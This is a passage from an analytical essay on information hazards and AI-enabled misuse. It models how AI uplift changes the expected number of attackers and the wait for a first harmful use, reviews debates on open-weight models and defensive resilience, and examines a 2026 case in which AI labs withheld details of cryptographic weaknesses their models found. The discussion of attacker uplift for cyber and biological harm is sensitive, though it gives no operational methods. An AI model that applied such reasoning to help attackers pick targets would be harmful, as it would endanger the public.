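Even a publication that leaves out the method can help an attacker. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) lists ways true information can lead to harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a weapon blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared group needs. News that something is possible can also make others more likely to succeed in copying it.

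Attention hazards arise because there are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to work out which are worth the effort. Discussing the most promising ones does part of that work for them, even if every fact is already public. So a document's presence in a library does not prove that attackers would have had the knowledge without that discussion, as al-Qaeda's memo about its enemies' warnings shows.

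Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a dull book by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### Multiplying the conditions

We can use the conditions for using published knowledge to make a rough estimate of how many people might misuse it. Each share in this table is a fraction of the people left after the row above. All the numbers are invented.

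| Condition | Share | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Population | | 1,000,000 |
| Aware of the technique | 0.5 | 500,000 |
| Have access to the instructions | 0.1 | 50,000 |
| Skilled enough to follow them | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| Equipped | 0.1 | 100 |
| Willing to cause harm | 0.001 | 0.1 |

For simplicity, "skilled" includes understanding, and "willing" includes persistence. The expected number of actors is 0.1, so there is about a 10 percent chance of at least one. If the skilled share rises tenfold, to 0.2, the expected number rises to 1. The chance of at least one is then about 63 percent, because the actual number can still be zero when the average is one.

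AI could cause such a rise. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift, U, as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. If performance is measured as the share of people who succeed, the skilled share can be multiplied by U. The Active Site estimate of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task would raise the expected number of actors from 0.1 to 0.14, and the ends of its uncertainty range would give 0.07 and 0.26.

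The ratio becomes infinite if nobody could do the task without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny, but the number of new actors may still be small. If AI raised the skilled share from zero to one in a thousand, the expected number in this example would rise from zero to 0.005, a much smaller increase than from 0.1 to 0.14. The estimate should therefore use the success rates as well as their ratio.

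Small errors in the shares also multiply. Suppose each of the five shares could be three times too high or too low. If all five were wrong in the same direction, the answer would be off by a factor of 243. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but the answer would still typically be uncertain by a factor of about 12, so if the estimate is 0.1, the true value could easily be 0.01 or 1. The method is more useful for finding which condition matters most than for predicting the number of attackers.

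### Correlations, teams and repeated attempts

The multiplication works only if each share is measured among the people left at that stage. In the example, 10 percent of skilled people have equipment, because many of them work in laboratories. In the whole population, the share might be 0.2 percent, and using that figure instead would make the answer 50 times too low.

It is harder to say how motive relates to skill and knowledge. Skilled people may be less willing than others to cause harm because they have careers to lose, but a person determined to cause harm will look for instructions and may take a course. If one person in a thousand is willing, the population contains 1,000 such people. Suppose half of them know of the technique, and half of those search hard enough to find the instructions. With the same shares for skill and equipment as before, the expected number of actors is 0.5,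 five times the first estimate.

Teams can combine their members' skills and equipment. If 2 percent of people have the skill and, independently, 10 percent have the equipment, there is about a 2 percent chance that at least one of ten people working separately has both. A team of ten needs only one member with the skill and one with the equipment, so its chance is about 12 percent. But the team must also recruit its members, keep them quiet and learn to work together.

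Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each attempt succeeds 5 percent of the time, 20 independent attempts give a 64 percent chance of at least one success. But attempts by the same group share the same mistakes. Suppose half of all groups always fail because of a fault in their plan that they never notice, and the other half succeed in 10 percent of attempts. The average chance of success on the first attempt is still 5 percent, but the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts drops to 44 percent.

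A group may also be arrested before it succeeds. If each failure carries a 10 percent chance of arrest, a group with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt has only about a 34 percent chance of ever succeeding, even if it never gives up. A group that learns from its failures would do better than any of these figures.

### The wait for the first user

To estimate a waiting time, we need to know how often people act as well as how many could. Suppose N actors work independently, and each acts at a rate of λ (lambda) per year. The chance that one of them has not acted by time t is e^(−λt), so the chance that none has is e^(−Nλt). The expected wait for the first is

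1/(Nλ).

Ordinary adoption often follows a logistic curve, the usual mathematical form of the S-curve. The share of people using the technique at time t is

F(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where t₀ is the time at which half of them use it and k sets how steeply the curve rises. The share is 10 percent when k(t − t₀) = −ln 9, and 90 percent when k(t − t₀) = ln 9. The time between the two is therefore 2 ln 9/k, or about 4.39/k.

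Harmful use can come early even when average adoption is slow. In a hypothetical example, 1 percent of firms use a new AI tool at first, and adoption takes ten years to go from 10 to 90 percent, so k is about 0.44. Fifty groups could use the tool to cause harm, each at a rate of 0.02 a year, so the expected wait for the first harmful use is 1/(50 × 0.02), or one year. By then only about 1.5 percent of firms use the tool, and reaching 10 percent will take more than four further years.

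It does not make early harm likely, though. With five capable groups, each with a rate of 0.002 per year, the expected wait would be 100 years. The two calculations have no number in common, so we can't estimate how soon someone will misuse a technology from how fast firms adopt it.

Actors also differ, so the estimate has to sum their individual rates. A thousand amateurs with a rate of 0.0001 a year each contribute 0.1 in total, while one skilled group with a rate of 0.2 contributes twice as much. The estimate also has to include preparation time. The Nth Country physicists worked part-time for three years to produce just a design. The rates may also change, because tools improve and a first success encourages imitators.

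An expected wait can be misleading when the rate is uncertain. Suppose the combined rate is equally likely to be 1 a year or 0.01 a year. The expected wait is then about 50 years, but there is a 32 percent chance of harmful use in the first year. For a technique that could kill many people, the chance of early use is the more useful number.

### Slow adoption does not protect against misuse

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy slowly, because firms have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they reject the inference people sometimes draw that misuse will also be slow, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They also accept that publicly available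 models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

They are less alarmed than others because they think society can build resilience, meaning it can make attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. In biology, for instance, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, since an attacker needs materials, equipment and tacit knowledge whatever AI can explain. Such measures work regardless of where the instructions came from. Limiting access to AI models, by contrast, depends on a single barrier, which could fail if someone found a much cheaper way to train such models.

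They also warn that restrictions on knowledge tend to expand. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

Kapoor and Narayanan take their main evidence from computer security. For years, free programs have been able to find software flaws far faster than people can, and these programs became mostly defensive tools. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

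Defenders are organisations too, which weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. Hospitals, schools and power companies have to find money, change their systems and train staff, the same obstacles that slow AI's economic effects. Slow adoption may therefore hold back defence more than attack. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American governments have done little to build resilience. Their best answer is that restricting models would gain only a few months, so the slow work of building resilience is necessary anyway.

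### Using the time before capabilities spread

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, concentrates on what to do with those months. Toner was answering a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. She objects that the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, although the cost of the best model keeps rising. Something that first requires a world-class computing cluster may run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

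Attackers need only a fixed level of ability, such as enough skill to break into a power grid. To keep that ability from them, a government would have to watch a growing number of ordinary computers. Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

She calls the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies can lengthen it by forecasting better or delaying the release of open models. They should use the time to strengthen defences, for example by stockpiling protective equipment or helping infrastructure companies prepare for attacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had made a similar case for adaptation as a complement to limits on AI.

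Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. The Active Site trial later found no significant increase in the number of novices who completed its core tasks. Her warning could still be right, since a buffer is supposed to begin before the danger arrives, but the result shows that it can be hard to estimate when a buffer will end. Governments may lose interest if they keep preparing for a danger that doesn't arrive.

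A harder problem for her proposal is that adapting may take longer than the buffer lasts. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyberattacks, as AISI measured, very few hospitals could rebuild their computer systems in that time. Toner accepts that adaptation might fail if AI advances very quickly or several threats arrive together. She still thinks using the time well is a better aim than trying to stop the spread permanently, and a partial defence would at least reduce the number of easy targets.

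### Expecting the barriers to fall within months

Many people in computer security think there is very little time left. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April 2026 that he expected that in about six months open-weight models would match the best models at finding software flaws (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). He said every ransomware gang would then be able to find and exploit flaws cheaply, without leaving traces on an AI company's service.

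Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies signed an open letter saying organisations had only months to prepare. Many signatories sell AI or security products, so they may profit from urgency, but they also see more attacks than anyone else.

Stamos's estimate of six months is close to the six-to-seven-month lag between models that Epoch AI measured in October. But that lag doesn't measure the rate of attacks, because a gang still has to find a victim, get through its defences and collect the money. It may also prefer stolen passwords if they work just as well. The position is strongest for software, where criminals already have a motive, and much weaker for biology, where users have to do the laboratory work.

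People who expect rapid change can reply that the trials tested old models. Better models might supply more of the judgment that people lack, and new techniques could improve open models that people have already downloaded. The 2025 trials don't rule this out. But supporting a specific date would require evidence that newer models remove the barrier that stops most people, and for biology the evidence so far is mostly expert opinion.

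### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

A recent case shows how developers make these judgments. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, and did not name the affected systems or publish their methods.

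Anthropic had handled two earlier discoveries differently.

| Announced in 2026 | What was affected | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | HAWK, a proposed standard, and a simplified version of the AES cipher | The attacks |
| 30 November | Two new encryption standards, slightly and only in theory | Research papers |
| 5 December | Some cryptography now in use | That weaknesses exist |

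HAWK was a digital signature method designed to resist future quantum computers. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model, working largely on its own for about 60 hours, found a flaw that experts had missed in two years of review. On the smallest test version, the attack cut the number of steps needed to find a secret key from roughly 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the July findings did not affect any system in use, so an attacker could do little with them.

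The November papers also carried little risk. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the papers weakened the mathematics behind the two standards only slightly. The attack would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports publishing those results, because defenders could learn from them before anyone was exposed. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at attacking cryptography, because the world was already replacing its older cryptographic systems.

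Two companies found the weaknesses separately, so others with similar models probably could too. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a forecast that Chinese open-weight models will make the same discoveries after six to nine months. Mowshowitz himself expects about 12 months, and both figures are guesses. The companies withheld their exact discovery dates, which makes it harder for outsiders to estimate how long another group would need. If three other organisations had suitable models and each would take a year on average, the expected wait for the first would be four months.

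**Ability to absorb and apply.** Without the method, an ordinary criminal gains almost nothing from the statement. The statement is most useful to a government or AI company that could find the weaknesses but had not seriously tried. Such a group now knows that the search can succeed, which is an idea hazard. It also knows some places not to look, because the companies said the newest US standards do not share the weaknesses.

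Complete silence might not have prevented this. In October, Birch had already relayed the observation that OpenAI's list of 376 new mathematical papers included none on cryptography, and reports that AI companies were quietly testing whether their models could break it.

**Value to defenders.** Post-quantum cryptography, a set of new standards built on different mathematics, already offers a remedy. Organisations can switch to these standards without knowing how the attack works, so withholding the method does them little harm; they mainly needed a reason to switch sooner. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies announced the discoveries three days before the companies' statement. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up the switch.

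Withholding details did have drawbacks. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes a week of increasingly dire online speculation that widely used encryption was broken and that banks might be vulnerable within days. Without those details, an organisation that can't replace all its systems at once also doesn't know which to replace first. The companies could have reduced this problem by naming the affected algorithms, but that would have shown attackers where to look.

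Besides limiting publication, the government asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause their research on breaking encryption, and all three did, according to reports Mowshowitz cites. One fear was that China might steal the results. He points out that a pause also means nobody learns in advance what will break, while AI in general keeps improving.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports care over disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because adversaries may make the same discoveries. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her argument is weaker if rivals are years behind, because a pause would then give defenders more time with little downside.

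Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to the new standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Mowshowitz wrote on 7 December that Anthropic had already paused its research for two months. If the six to nine months run from the start of that pause, they end between April and July 2027, when the companies may still be switching. If they run from December, they end between June and September. Most organisations have fewer engineers and will take longer to switch. Switching also can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored, if the old encryption later proves breakable.
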